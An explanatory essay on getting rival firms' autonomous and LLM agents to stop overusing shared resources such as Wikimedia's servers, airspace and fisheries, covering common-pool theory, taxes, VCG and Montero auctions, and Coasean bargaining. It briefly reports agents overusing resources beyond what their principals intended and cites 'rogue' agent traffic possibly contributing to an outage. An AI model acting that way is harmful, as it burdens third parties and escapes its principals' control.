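# Coordinating rival firms' autonomous agents to prevent overuse of shared resources

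## Why rival agents overuse what they share

An autonomous agent is a program that chooses and carries out actions for a firm or person, called its principal, with little step-by-step instruction. Many of the newest are LLM agents, in which a software loop lets a large language model plan, act through tools and observe the results. Competing firms' agents increasingly draw on the same limited resources, such as public web servers, stored energy, low-altitude airspace and fish stocks, and each firm gains by taking more than is good for the firms as a group. Coordinating these agents means getting them to limit their use by the right amount, even though no firm controls the others' agents or can see the others' needs and costs.

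Wikipedia's servers are one example. *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* (Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto, 2025) reported that demand for the site's content had grown sharply since the start of 2024, especially for the 144 million images, videos and other files in its media library. Much of the growth came from crawlers, programs that copy pages in bulk, in this case mostly to train AI models. Engadget's *Wikipedia is struggling with voracious AI bot crawlers* reported that bandwidth for multimedia downloads had risen by 50 per cent and that bots accounted for 65 per cent of the most expensive traffic. Crawler traffic costs more because crawlers read everything, including obscure pages that only the core data centre can serve. Human readers tend to look up the same few things, and Wikimedia keeps copies of those in data centres near them.

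Several AI companies are straining the Wikimedia Foundation's servers at once. In IBM's *Can humans and bots share the Internet?*, Lane Becker, who runs the foundation's commercial subsidiary, said that "a lot of these organizations are slamming our servers". By March 2026 the foundation was blocking or throttling about a quarter of all automated requests, according to its *Quo Vadis, Crawlers?* (2026). LLM agents have since added to the crawlers' traffic. In *OpenAI “rogue” agent activities found on Wikimedia projects* (2026), the foundation reported millions of requests from agents it believes OpenAI operated, and said this traffic may have contributed to a partial outage of one of its query services in May.

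These operators can overuse the servers without meaning any harm, because each gets the full benefit of its own requests but bears only a small part of the slowdown those requests cause.

Economists call such servers a common-pool resource: a resource from which users are hard to exclude and in which one user's take leaves less for the others. The political economist Elinor Ostrom distinguished the resource system from the units people draw from it in *An institutional approach to the study of self-organization and self-governance*, a chapter of her book *Governing the Commons* (1990). Many people can use a system such as a fishing ground, a canal or (her example) a mainframe computer at the same time. But they can't share the units, because a fish that one boat catches is gone for everyone else. Nobody can overuse a weather forecast, because one person's use of it leaves no less for others.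 The same is true of Wikipedia's text, but server capacity that one user takes up is unavailable to the rest.

A common-pool resource may also be open access, meaning that nobody limits who uses it or how much they take. *The Problem of the Commons* (Stavins, 2011) distinguishes resources that a group holds in common, and can therefore govern, from those that anyone may use. Most of the argument about rival agents concerns how to move a resource from open access to something like common ownership.

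### A worked example

Suppose each agent chooses to use x units of a shared resource and earns x(12 − X), where X is the total used by all the agents. Each unit is worth 12 − X, so each extra unit lowers the value of all the others by one.

Together the agents earn X(12 − X), which reaches its maximum of 36 at X = 6. An efficient allocation, meaning the division of use that gives the greatest total benefit to all users, therefore has a total use of 6, and any total above that is overuse. For now, it doesn't matter how the 6 is divided among the agents.

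When two agents choose separately, each can gain by taking more. If both take 3 units, each earns 18. But an agent that expects its rival to take 3 does better by taking 4.5, which earns it 20.25 and reduces the rival's earnings to 13.5. In general, the best reply to a rival's y units is (12 − y)/2, and each agent's choice is the best reply to the other's only when both take 4. This is an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. Together the agents use 8 units and earn 32, but they would earn 36 if each took 3.

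The missing 4 comes from a loss that neither agent counts. When an agent takes one more unit, it notices the fall in value of the units it already holds and leaves out the same fall in its rival's. The more agents there are, the larger the part of the damage that lands on somebody else. With n agents, each takes 12/(n + 1):

| Agents | Each takes | Total use | Each earns | All earn together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
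| 1 | 6 | 6 | 36 | 36 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| 5 | 2 | 10 | 4 | 20 |
| 11 | 1 | 11 | 1 | 11 |

As the number grows further, total use approaches 12 and the joint gain approaches zero. Real fisheries have also been heavily overused. Stavins cites an estimate that nine ships would have been efficient for Pacific halibut in the Bering Sea, where 140 were working, and another that New England's lobster fishers had set nearly a million traps in 1966, when about 450,000 would have been efficient. Those fisheries already had some restrictions, so overuse might have been worse under pure open access.

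The example leaves out customers, since "efficient" here refers only to what the users earn. Ostrom also limited her own analysis to users who cannot affect the price of what they sell. When firms can affect the price, an agreement to take less of the resource can also be an agreement to sell less at a higher price.

### What each firm knows and the others do not

Overuse is easy to prevent when the firms are identical. A fixed limit of 3 units each, called a quota, lets the two firms earn 36 together. Setting quotas is harder when the firms differ in ways that only they know.

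Suppose the first of two firms earns x(16 − X) instead of x(12 − X), where x is its own use and X is total use, and only that firm knows it. Equal quotas of 3 now earn 30 for the first firm and 18 for the second, or 48 together. Each unit is worth 4 more to the first firm than to the second, so the best allocation gives the first firm every unit. It should use 8, which earns 8 × 8 = 64. The quotas therefore lose a quarter of the possible benefit, even though both firms comply and total use is 6, below the best total of 8. If the second firm had known about the 16, the two would have done better with no quotas, because their separate choices would have settled near 6.7 and 2.7 units and earned 51.6 together.

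Simply asking firms for their figures is unreliable, because a firm whose true figure is 12 could claim 16, receive the 8 units and earn 32 with them, against 18 under the equal quotas. If claiming 16 carries no penalty, every firm will claim it. The second firm also has no reason to accept an allocation of zero unless it receives a transfer, a payment made as part of the arrangement. Any transfer between 18 and 34 would leave both firms better off than under the quotas, but to find that sum someone first has to learn that the other firm's true figure is 16.

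So far the private information (facts relevant to the allocation that only one firm or its agent knows) has been about value or cost, but a firm may also have private information about the state of the resource. Suppose the 12 falls to 8 for both firms, and only one firm's sensors detect the change. The best total is now 4 units, worth 16, while the old quotas keep total use at 6, worth 12. Ostrom observed that fishers learn the shape of a fishing ground by working it, whereas the internal structure of a groundwater basin may stay unknown until someone pays geologists to study it. A firm that pays for such a study may well prefer not to share the findings with its rivals.

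A firm's actual use can also be hard for its rival to observe. In the first example, a firm that secretly takes 4.5 units against a quota of 3 gains 2.25 while its rival loses 4.5, and the rival sees only that its own units have become less productive. This problem is acute for Wikimedia. Its engineers can measure the load on the servers, but many crawlers imitate ordinary browsers and send their requests through "residential proxies", services that rent out people's home and mobile connections. According to the Wikimedia Foundation, these networks can span hundreds of millions of internet addresses.

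These kinds of ignorance need different remedies. An accurate meter shows how much a firm took, but not how much it needed. Measurement also can't remove all uncertainty, since, as Ostrom pointed out, even users who know a resource well have to guess what the others will do. *Social Dilemmas in Computational Ecosystems* shows that such dilemmas can arise even without bad incentives, when programs built for a single common goal each act on local information that is late or uncertain.

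### From fisheries to software

The theory comes from the study of fisheries. In *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, Gordon (1954) argued that what people called depletion or overexploitation was mostly a symptom of the sea's resources yielding "no economic rent". Rent here is the surplus left after the costs of fishing, and the bottom of the table above shows it disappearing. Feeny, Berkes and colleagues (1990) note that economists usually credit Gordon and Anthony Scott with the first modern statement of the theory, but that a lecturer named Lloyd had made much the same point in the 1830s.

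The best-known account of this problem is Garrett Hardin's "The Tragedy of the Commons" (1968), which describes a pasture open to all. A herder who adds an animal gets the full benefit but bears only a share of the damage from overgrazing, so he and every other herder keep adding animals until the pasture is ruined. Stavins thinks Hardin is wrong about the ruin. Herders and fishers stop adding effort once it costs more than it brings in, which normally happens before the resource is gone. Open access instead produces too much labour and equipment, tiny profits and a badly depleted stock, which Stavins calls "bad enough".

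In *Reflections on the Commons*, another chapter of her 1990 book, Ostrom set out Hardin's story as a game for two herders. If both limit their herds, each makes 10. If both graze as many animals as they like, each makes nothing. If only one holds back, he loses 1 and the other makes 11. Whatever the other does, each herder does better by overgrazing, so both end up with nothing. Ostrom accepted this reasoning but objected to the habit of treating the rules of the game as fixed. Unlike the jailed prisoners in the famous dilemma, herders can change their situation by talking, signing a contract or appointing a guard. She wanted to know why some manage to do so and others fail.

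Turner (1993), in *The Tragedy of the Commons and Distributed AI Systems*, extended Hardin's argument to artificial agents, arguing that programs sharing a resource near its capacity would overuse it, as Hardin's herders do. Turner's abstract repeats Hardin's exaggeration by calling the resource "doomed". As remedies, Turner considered conventions among the agents, privatisation of the resource, and coercion to which the agents had agreed.

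### Resources that grow back

A server's capacity is available again a second later. A fish stock recovers at a speed that depends on how many fish remain, and this makes today's overuse a cost for every later year as well. The usual model is the logistic one that Stavins sets out:

growth per year = δS(1 − S/K)

S is the stock, K is the largest stock the environment can support, and δ is the growth rate when the stock is small. Suppose K = 100 and δ = 0.4. A stock of 50 then grows by 10 a year. Growth falls to 6.4 at a stock of 80, because the fish crowd one another, and at a stock of 20, because too few are left to breed. So 10 is the maximum sustainable yield, the largest take that regrowth can replace indefinitely. Fishers who take 12 every year will deplete the stock, whatever its initial size.

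Fish are cheaper to catch when they are plentiful, so unless fishing costs nothing, the efficient catch, ignoring impatience, is somewhat below the maximum sustainable yield and keeps the stock above 50. If the catch is proportional to both effort and stock, as Stavins assumes, the fishery's total long-run profit is E(a − bE), where E is total effort and a and b are constants. This has the same form as X(12 − X), so the small example describes a fishery whose stock has had time to settle. In both, open access leads to exactly twice the efficient effort.

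Hardin's word "ruin" fits in one setting, where the shared resource is a species with a minimum viable population, below which its numbers fall even if nobody takes any more. Nineteenth-century hunters drove the passenger pigeon to extinction without shooting every bird.

Whether a firm leaves fish in the water depends on how much it values future fish and on who will catch them. Suppose a fish left alone becomes 1.3 fish next year, and a firm values next year's fish at 0.95 of this year's. To a sole owner, waiting is worth 1.3 × 0.95 = 1.235 fish, so it waits. A firm with one equal rival expects to catch only half of those 1.3 fish. This has the same effect on its decision as halving the value it places on next year's fish. Waiting is then worth 0.65 × 0.95, or about 0.62 fish, so the firm fishes now.

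That calculation is too pessimistic because it covers only one year. A firm that keeps using the resource also suffers from every later shortage, and its rivals can respond to its overuse by taking more themselves. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) draws on theory in which users deplete a shared stock if they are impatient enough and can preserve it if they give later payoffs enough weight. In the paper's own calculations for a shared energy reserve, even purely self-interested users preserve the reserve when they value each later round at 0.95 of the one before, and drain it when they value the future much less.

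Ostrom contrasted village fishers, who hope their grandchildren will fish the same bay, with large trawlers that can move along the coast once a ground is empty. A crawler's operator seems closer to the trawler, because it can move on to the next website, and so it may have less reason to be patient. Wikipedia's volunteers and donors, like a fish stock, are slow to replace. The Wikimedia Foundation worries that people who get information from search summaries and chatbots are less likely to learn where it came from or follow a link back, so fewer will become volunteers or donors.

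### Who governs the agents

The possible remedies depend on who has power over the agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), which the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government and published in August, sorts deployments into three tiers by the least governance that any two interacting agents have in common.

Under singular governance, one organisation runs every agent. Overuse can still happen. For example, agents that share a daily allowance of calls to a software service may use it up long before the reset, since none of them has a reason to save calls. But the organisation can change any agent's instructions or limits. Under federated governance, several organisations put their agents into a shared environment and accept common rules, which they either negotiate among themselves or take from a mediating party such as a marketplace.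 Each organisation still controls only its own agents. In open environments, no central body governs, and agents deal with unknown counterparties on public infrastructure, under whatever standards their owners have adopted.

Rival firms fall in the last two tiers because none of them will give a competitor control of its agents. An operator can move between these two tiers. Anonymous crawlers on Wikipedia belong to the open environment, but the Wikimedia Foundation offers higher request limits to operators who identify themselves. An operator who accepts in effect joins a federation in which the foundation alone makes the rules.

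Reid and colleagues add a complication that Gordon's fishers did not face, which is that an agent may overuse a resource without its principal ever having asked it to. An agent may ignore the health of the resource unless its task includes it, and even then it may weigh the present against the future differently than its principal intended. It is not yet clear how common this is among rival firms. The companies that the researchers consulted in mid-2026 rarely connected several agents deliberately, even internally, so much of the evidence on competing LLM agents comes from simulations, and the rest has to come from people and older kinds of automation.

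There are four competing views on how to reduce such agents' total use to the efficient level and allocate it to the firms that can make the best use of it. The first is that an authority should price or auction use of the resource, so that each firm pays for the loss it causes the others. The second is that firms can reach the same result by contract, paying those that give up some of their use. The third, which follows Ostrom, is that the users should write and enforce the rules themselves. Finally, many engineers hope to use technical protocols that let agents exchange and adjust their plans before any of them acts, without revealing the private data behind those plans.

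## The case for an authority that prices or auctions use

Two firms overuse a resource when neither counts the loss it causes the other. An authority that controls access can make them count it by charging for use. In the earlier example, each firm earned x(12 − X). When both use 3 units, one more unit from either firm lowers the value of each of its rival's 3 units by one, a loss of 3. If the authority charges 3 per unit, each firm earns x(9 − X), its best reply to a rival's 3 units is 3, and total use settles at the efficient 6 without a quota. Economists call this charge a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou, who wrote about the idea in 1920.

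Economists have also designed payments under which each agent does best by reporting its true needs, whatever the other agents report. An authority that uses them doesn't have to trust anyone, know the firms' costs in advance, or change the agents, which can keep pursuing their own firms' profit. If each agent pays for the harm its use does to others, self-interest and truthful reporting lead to the efficient allocation.

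### What a plain tax or quota requires

A charge of 3 works only if the authority knows that both firms' figure is 12. Suppose one firm's figure is 16 instead, so that it should use 8 units and the other none. The right charges are zero for the first firm, whose use harms nobody, and 8 per unit for the second, because each unit it took would cost the first firm 8. If the authority keeps charging both firms 3, they use about 5.7 and 1.7 units, worth a total of 56.9 before tax. That is more than the 48 from equal quotas, since the firm with the greater need can buy more, but well short of the 64 that the right charges would produce.

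Quotas have the same problem. Making them tradable helps units reach the firms that need them most, but the authority still has to choose the total. Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper (2025) note in *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* that a Pigouvian tax needs an authority with enough information to price the harm quite accurately and enough power to collect it.

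In 1974 the economist Martin Weitzman worked out when an authority without full information should prefer a tax to a quota. With full information, either can reach the same result. Without it, a tax fixes the cost of an extra unit but leaves total use uncertain, while a quota fixes total use but leaves the cost uncertain. Suppose several firms send traffic to a public server. The value to them of one more unit starts at either 10 or 14, with equal chances, and falls by one with each unit used. If every unit does 4 worth of harm to other visitors, the best total is 6 or 10, and a tax of 4 produces the best total in both cases. A quota of 8 misses it by two units in either case, which loses 2 in value. But if the server handles 8 units easily and crashes at 9, the quota prevents the crash that the tax would cause half the time.

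Under Weitzman's general rule, a tax does better than a quota when the harm from an extra unit rises more slowly than the firms' value for it falls, and a quota does better when the harm rises faster. The choice matters more when the authority is more uncertain about the firms' costs. In *Prices versus Quantities in Fisheries Models*, Jensen and Vestergaard (2003) concluded that taxes are likely to beat tradable quotas for schooling fish that boats can find without searching, provided the cost of catching them rises steeply enough. They found that Weitzman's rule also applies to schooling fish that boats have to search for, but that it might fail in what they call a search fishery, where the cost of catching one more fish depends on how many are left.

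Low-altitude airspace is more like the server that crashes, because only a limited number of drones can safely use a corridor at once. An authority may therefore fix the number of slots, but it still has to find out who needs them most.

### The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payment

A mechanism is a rule that turns the agents' reports into an allocation and, where allowed, payments. It is incentive compatible if each agent does best by reporting truthfully. The best-known example is the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, or VCG, which three economists developed in separate papers. The authority asks each agent what every possible allocation is worth to it, chooses the allocation with the largest reported total, and then charges each agent as follows:

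payment = (best total the others could have had without this agent) − (total the others get now)

This is the loss that the agent's presence causes everyone else. An agent's gain is the value of what it receives minus the payment, which comes to:

gain = (its own value + the others' value) − (best total the others could have had without it)

The agent can't affect the last term, which depends only on what the others report. It therefore does best when the sum in the first bracket is as large as possible, and that sum is the total the authority is already trying to maximise. A false report can only make the authority maximise a different total. This holds whatever the others report, even if they lie, so economists call truth-telling a dominant strategy.

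Suppose an airspace authority has four identical slots and three delivery companies' agents want them. Agent A values its first slot at 10, a second at 6 and a third at 2. The four highest values across the three agents are A's 10 and 6, B's 9 and C's 8, so A gets two slots and B and C get one each.

| Agent | Value of successive slots | Slots won | Others' total without it | Others' total with it | Pays | Gains |
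|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 6, 2 | 2 | 26 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| B | 9, 5, 1 | 1 | 28 | 24 | 4 | 5 |
| C | 8, 4, 1 | 1 | 30 | 25 | 5 | 3 |

If A stayed away, B and C would each get a second slot, worth 5 to B and 4 to C, so A pays 9. C pays more than B for the same thing because C's slot would otherwise go to B, who values a second slot at 5, while B's would go to C, who values a second slot at 4.

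To win a third slot, A has to claim that the slot is worth more than 8, which is C's value for its only slot. B and C then get a total value of only 9, so A's bill rises from 9 to 17. A pays 8 more for a slot worth 2 to it, and its gain drops from 7 to 1. That loss of 6 equals the loss to the three agents as a group, since the total value of the slots falls from 33 to 27. Understating also leaves A worse off. If A claims that a second slot is worth only 3, B takes that slot, and A's bill falls by 5 but it loses a slot worth 6.

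When a single item is for sale, VCG becomes Vickrey's second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Ng and colleagues note that a truthful agent can't lose by taking part if every possible allocation is worth at least zero to it. But agents have to disclose their values to the authority unless it runs the auction on encrypted bids.

### Montero's auction

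The number of slots was fixed at four, but an authority often doesn't know how much use to allow. In *A Simple Auction Mechanism for the Optimal Allocation of the Commons*, Montero (2008) designed an auction in which the firms' bids determine the number of licences, each permitting one unit of use.

Simpler schemes had failed to get honest reports. In one, proposed by the economist Evan Kwerel in 1977, the regulator issues licences and promises to buy back spare ones. Both the number of licences and the buy-back price depend on the firms' reported needs. Montero proved that if the regulator gives the licences away, every firm's best plan is to exaggerate its needs as much as possible and sell the extra licences back. If the regulator auctions them at a single price instead, firms tend to understate their needs to keep that price low.

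Suppose two firms want to use a resource, and a firm that holds x licences values one more at 12 − 2x. Their use harms the public, and when total use is X units, one more unit does harm worth X. The authority knows this harm but not how much the firms value licences.

First, each firm submits a sealed demand schedule, which lists how many licences it would buy at each price. An honest firm would list none at a price of 12, two at 8, three at 6 and so on.

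For each firm, the authority then calculates a supply schedule from the harm to the public and the *other* firm's bids. Here the first licence would cost a firm about 4, and the price rises by 2/3 of a unit with each additional licence. The firm's own bid crosses this schedule at 3 licences and a price of 6. The calculation for its rival gives the same result, so the authority issues 6 licences in total at a price of 6. This total is efficient because one more licence would be worth 6 to the firms and do 6 worth of harm.

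Each firm pays 18 for its licences and soon afterwards gets part of it back. The payback is this fraction of what the firm paid:

payback fraction = 1 − (harm the firm causes) ÷ (price × licences)

The harm the firm does is the area under its supply schedule, which is 15, so it gets back 3, or a sixth of its payment. Comparing outcomes with and without the firm also gives 15. Without it, its rival would hold 4 licences instead of 3, which is worth 5 to the rival, and the harm to the public would be 8 instead of 18, a reduction of 10.

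Without the payback, a firm could profit by understating its demand. A truthful firm would gain 9, but one that understated its demand and bought only 2.4 licences would push the price down to 5.6 and gain 9.6. With the payback, a truthful firm gains 12 and the same understatement gains about 11.5. Returning all the money would also be a mistake, because a firm that paid nothing for licences would ask for as many as it could get. The right payback leaves each firm paying exactly for the harm it causes, as in VCG. A firm's own bid doesn't change its supply schedule; it only picks a point on that schedule. Bidding the true demand schedule picks the best point whatever the other firms have bid.

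Paybacks shrink quickly as firms join, because each firm has less influence on the price. Montero calculated that the fraction paid back is 1/(4n − 2) for n identical firms in a case with the same proportions as this one. That is 10 per cent for three firms, 2.6 per cent for ten and less than 0.3 per cent for a hundred. With a hundred firms, the auction amounts to a Pigouvian tax at a rate that the bids reveal.

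The auction also works when the total is fixed, as with the four slots, and then produces the same allocation and revenue as Vickrey's method. It can also lead firms to invest the right amount in cleaner or leaner technology, if the authority sells the next period's licences before they invest. Montero argued that the allocation stays efficient even if the bidders collude.

The design assumes that the authority can measure each firm's use accurately, but *A Montero auction mechanism for regulating unobserved use of the commons* (2015) proposes an enforcement tax for when it can see only total use. The basic version also deals with harm to outsiders, such as pollution, whereas rival crawlers and fishing boats mostly harm one another. A follow-up, *An Auction Mechanism for the Commons*, extends the design to firms that harm one another.

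### Quotas without payments

If the four slots were free, A could claim that a third was worth 9 to it and lose nothing by the lie. Harrison and Lagunoff (2017), in *Dynamic Mechanism Design for a Global Commons*, examined how well an authority can do when it collects reports but has only quotas to offer in return. Their users are countries that draw on a shared stock, such as the carbon held in forests and fossil fuels. In each period a country's benefit is

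θ log(its own use) + (1 − θ) log(stock left over)

where θ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight it gives to use as against conservation. Only the country itself knows its θ.

If the agency knew every θ, the best quota would let each of n countries take a share θ(1 − d)/n of the stock per period, where d combines the countries' patience with the rate at which the stock renews itself. With four countries and d at 0.9, a country whose θ is 0.8 would take 2 per cent of the stock and one whose θ is 0.4 would take 1 per cent. Harrison and Lagunoff proved that when θ is private and d is close enough to 1, the best quota replaces the true θ with the average θ expected beforehand. If 0.9 is close enough and every θ from 0.4 to 0.8 was equally likely, each of the four countries would take 1.5 per cent, whatever θ they report. According to *Dynamic Mechanism Design for a Global Commons*, this is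 true even when the private information is negligible.

A country with a low θ gets the full benefit of its own use but shares the benefit of conservation with everyone else, so it wants to take more than any efficient plan allows. If a higher report brings a larger quota, it will send the higher report, as will everyone else. In the slot auction, A faced the same temptation, and a bill for 8 removed it. An agency without payments can't charge countries this way. The model allows it to offer more now in exchange for less later, but the best plan doesn't use such trades, and only a quota that ignores the reports gives nobody a reason to lie.

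Harrison and Lagunoff showed that the full-information quota becomes achievable again if the countries can pay one another. They adapted a 1979 scheme in which the payments always sum to zero. They doubted that governments would accept it, because countries with a high need to use the resource would have to pay those with a low need, and they expected the payers to be mostly poorer countries. This obstacle seems smaller for competing companies, which routinely buy things from one another, though a start-up with a great need and little cash might still object.

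### Payments without reports, and agents that are still learning

All the mechanisms so far that adjust to firms' private needs require them to report those needs. Andrei and Garlappi (2025), in *The Quiet Hand of Regulation*, a paper presented at the 2026 meeting of the American Economic Association, propose "Coasean transfers" that do without reports. Each agent acts on what it knows, and once the result is visible it receives

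(its own action − the average action) × price

where the price depends on an outcome that everyone can observe. For an activity that does harm the price is negative, so agents that do more of it than average pay and the rest receive.

Suppose the operators of many crawlers send an average of 100,000 requests each in an hour, and the server's measured slowdown sets the price at $1 per thousand requests. Operators pay that price for requests above the average and receive it for requests below, so one that sent 120,000 pays $20 and one that sent 80,000 receives $20. The payments sum to zero because differences from an average always do. In a quiet hour the price would be close to zero. An operator with private reasons to expect a busy hour also expects a higher price, so it sends fewer requests without having to tell anyone why.

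The regulator needs to know how much each request adds to the slowdown and how much society minds, but not the operators' needs or forecasts. To set the best fixed tax, it would need to know how costs and benefits vary across firms. Andrei and Garlappi prove that their transfers give the best result possible when each agent acts only on its own information, though VCG can do better by pooling the reports. They also show that everyone would vote for the transfers before learning their own circumstances, but a company that already knows it is a heavy user may vote against them.

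The proof assumes a vast number of agents, each too small to affect the average or the price. Two rival firms are far from meeting that assumption. When one firm adds a unit, the average rises by half a unit, so the firm pays for only half of what it added. The transfers therefore look better suited to thousands of crawlers than to two trawler fleets in one bay.

VCG also assumes that agents know what a slot is worth to them, but a new delivery agent may not know until it has flown the route. Ng and colleagues extend the mechanism to agents with different learning methods and planning horizons. Their survey also covers "bandit" versions, in which the authority tries different allocations over many rounds and uses the agents' reports of how each one turned out to gradually improve its estimates of their values.

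This experimenting causes losses. To learn that A's third slot is worth 2, the authority has to take a slot from someone else, and the group loses 6 in a round when it takes C's. Until the estimates are good, the payments will only roughly match the real harm, so truthful reporting may not be quite the best policy. The authority also can't rely on waiting for the agents to learn. Ng and colleagues cite a theorem that agents who keep updating their beliefs about one another approach an equilibrium, provided they never rule out the strategies the others actually use, but in the two-firm example that equilibrium is the one in which each takes 4 units.

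### Mediating the choice of agent

An authority could also step in earlier, when firms decide what kind of agent to deploy. Madmon and Tennenholtz treat this decision as a separate game in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*. In one example, two companies use agents to bargain over a contract. Each can pick a strong or a cheap model, and the second can also give its agent a tool that looks up market prices. Without intervention, both choose cheap models, the second adds the tool, and each earns 3.90. With strong models and no tool, they would earn 3.91 and 4.23. If a platform bans the tool, they still choose cheap models but earn 4.62 and 3.85. The ban raises their combined earnings, though the second company earns slightly less than it did before.

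A mediator can also offer payments, sometimes without having to make them. Suppose two companies' agents can communicate in ordinary language or in a structured format. If both use the same one, the company that prefers it gains 5 and the other gains 3. If they use different ones, each loses 2. The mediator promises 8 to any company that chooses ordinary language when the other doesn't. Each company then does better by choosing ordinary language, whatever the other does, so both choose it and the mediator pays nothing.

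This trick doesn't carry over to overuse. It works because once both companies are using ordinary language, neither would want to switch, even without the promise. In the two-firm example, restraint isn't an equilibrium, since a firm gains 2.25 by taking 4.5 units instead of 3. To reward restraint, a mediator would have to pay each firm at least 2.25 every time, or 4.5 in all, but restraint adds only 4 to their joint earnings. A fine of more than 2.25 would work and might never have to be collected, but only somebody with power over the firms can impose one.

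### Computation, money and jurisdiction

To run VCG, an authority has to find the best allocation and then find it again with each agent left out. For four identical slots, this takes little more than sorting nine numbers. But a delivery drone needs a connected chain of slots along its route, and even 20 different slots can form more than a million combinations, each with a potentially different value. Finding the best allocation can then be extremely slow. The authority could settle for a good approximation, but the argument for honesty depends on it picking the best allocation. If it doesn't, an agent may gain from a false report that shifts the approximation in its favour.

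Designers usually respond by simplifying what the agents can ask for. In Montero's auction the licences are interchangeable, so the authority only has to add and subtract demand schedules. Coasean transfers need only an average and a price. With simple bids, however, a drone may win half of its route and have no use for it.

Handling the revenue is a more serious problem. With the tax of 3 per unit, total use is efficient, but each firm keeps only 9, compared with 16 under open access. The firms therefore have good reason to oppose the tax unless they get the revenue back. But refunds that depend on a firm's own use or bids change its incentives. Montero found no way to return exactly what the auction collects while preserving the auction's other properties. He suggested basing each firm's refund on what the other firms would have paid if it had been absent, which its own bid can't affect.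 For identical firms with straight-line demand and harm, the refunds would total between 60 and 150 per cent of the revenue with three firms, and between 90 and 111 per cent with ten. With ten firms, an authority that can't run a deficit could promise to return only 90 per cent of the calculated refunds.

This is harder when there are only a few indivisible slots. In the airspace example, if a fourth slot is worth nothing to any agent, the same formula would return only 4 of the 18 collected.

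These designs also assume that the authority wants what is best for everyone. A government that values revenue above company profits has a reason to depart from the efficient allocation. *The management of natural resources under asymmetry of information* (Gaudet and Lasserre, 2015) reviews the case of an owner who hires a firm to extract a resource without knowing its costs. The owner has to leave the firm some profit, called an information rent, so that it won't exaggerate those costs. To keep this rent down, the owner treats extraction as more expensive than it is. An authority that deals with the same agents every hour also has to resist using what it has learned. Harrison and Lagunoff note that if their agency used truthful early reports to set better quotas later, countries would no longer report truthfully at the start.

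An authority without jurisdiction can do much less. Madmon and Tennenholtz accept that payments suit platforms that already charge for computing or access, and that open-source and decentralised systems often have nobody to impose them. An airspace regulator can ground a drone whose owner hasn't paid. The Wikimedia Foundation could charge for the higher request limits it offers operators who identify themselves, but it can't bill an operator whose crawler is hidden behind home internet connections.

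Harrison and Lagunoff do describe quotas that can work even if an agency can only recommend them. The countries agree that if anyone takes too much, they will all deplete the stock faster for a time, and faster still if anyone refuses to take part. The agency has to monitor only the stock, not each user. When needs are private, these punishments also must not depend on the countries' reports, or a country could choose its report to get a milder punishment. The threat works because, in their model, losses grow without limit as the stock runs out. It would be much weaker against a crawler operator that can move on to another website.

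## The case for contracts between the firms

Firms that share a loss have a reason to negotiate to avoid it, even if no authority can tax them. In the first example, two firms that chose separately each used 4 units and earned 16. If one cuts back to 3, it loses 1 and its rival gains 4, so any payment from the rival between 1 and 4 would leave both better off. They could go further and sign a contract in which each promises to use only 3 as long as the other does. Each would then earn 18 without either paying the other.

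Ronald Coase put this argument in general form in 1960. If bargaining costs nothing and everyone knows who holds which rights, the parties will reach an efficient allocation whoever holds the rights at the start. The argument also holds when the firms differ. In the pair where the first firm's figure was 16 and the second's was 12, the firms earn 44.4 and 7.1 under open access. The first would earn 64 if the second stayed out, so both gain if the first pays the second between 7.1 and 19.6 to do so. If they start with equal tradable quotas of 4 instead, they earn 32 and 16, so both gain if the first buys the second's quota for between 16 and 32. The first firm ends up with all 8 units either way, but the second can expect to collect more when it has a quota to sell.

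Neither firm has to explain its business to a regulator. The first only has to decide what the extra units are worth to it, and the second only has to decide how much it would accept to leave.

### Bargaining by software

Coase knew that bargaining usually takes considerable effort, because the parties have to find one another, agree on terms and enforce them. Economists call these burdens transaction costs. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier argues that AI agents could reduce them enough for private deals to replace much of what governments now do through rules. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He starts from the point that a central planner can't know the particular circumstances of millions of people, whereas each person's agent could learn that person's circumstances.

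In one of Krier's examples, a family with an asthmatic child has its agent broadcast a high price for diesel trucks to enter the street. A delivery company's agent compares that price with the cost of a detour and either pays or reroutes the truck. When a neighbour in labour needs to get to hospital, everyone's agents drop the price to zero. Krier expects negotiations that now cost $10,000 in legal fees to cost pennies, and he expects automated escrow (money that software holds until both sides have performed) and reputation systems to do much of the enforcing. Ten thousand residents near a factory could also form a coalition almost instantly and name a single price for accepting its pollution.

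Others share this expectation. Horton, Shahidi and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Coasean Singularity?* that many transaction costs are labour costs, which advanced AI would lower. Obadia (2026) writes in a programme thesis for the British research funder ARIA that AI is already "collapsing" transaction costs.

Krier accepts that somebody has to decide who holds which rights before the agents start bargaining, and he leaves that to existing law and democratic politics. Courts still have to make a trucking company pay the fee its agent agreed to, and they can't enforce a contract against a crawler operator that nobody can identify.

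Even with all of that in place, an agent that negotiates in milliseconds has the same reason as a human negotiator to misstate what its firm would accept.

### The Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that this temptation can make it impossible for any bargaining procedure to produce a trade every time the buyer values the item more than the seller does. The proof assumes one seller and one buyer, each of whom knows only what the item is worth to itself. Neither can be sure beforehand that a trade is worthwhile, either may walk away, and nobody else puts in money.

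Suppose one drone company holds a slot and another wants it. The slot is worth c to the seller and v to the buyer, and each number is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If they traded every time v was above c, their combined gain would average 1/6 per meeting.

Suppose the buyer and seller each submit a sealed price, and they trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is higher. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson worked out an equilibrium of this game, in which a seller with cost c asks for 2c/3 + 1/4 and a buyer with value v offers 2v/3 + 1/12. A seller with a cost of 0.3 asks for 0.45, and a buyer with a value of 0.5 offers about 0.42. They don't trade, although a trade would have gained them 0.2 together.

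In this equilibrium they trade only when v exceeds c by at least 1/4. They miss the 44 per cent of worthwhile trades with the smallest gains. Their average gain is 9/64, about 84 per cent of the possible 1/6. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no voluntary procedure without a subsidy has a higher average gain.
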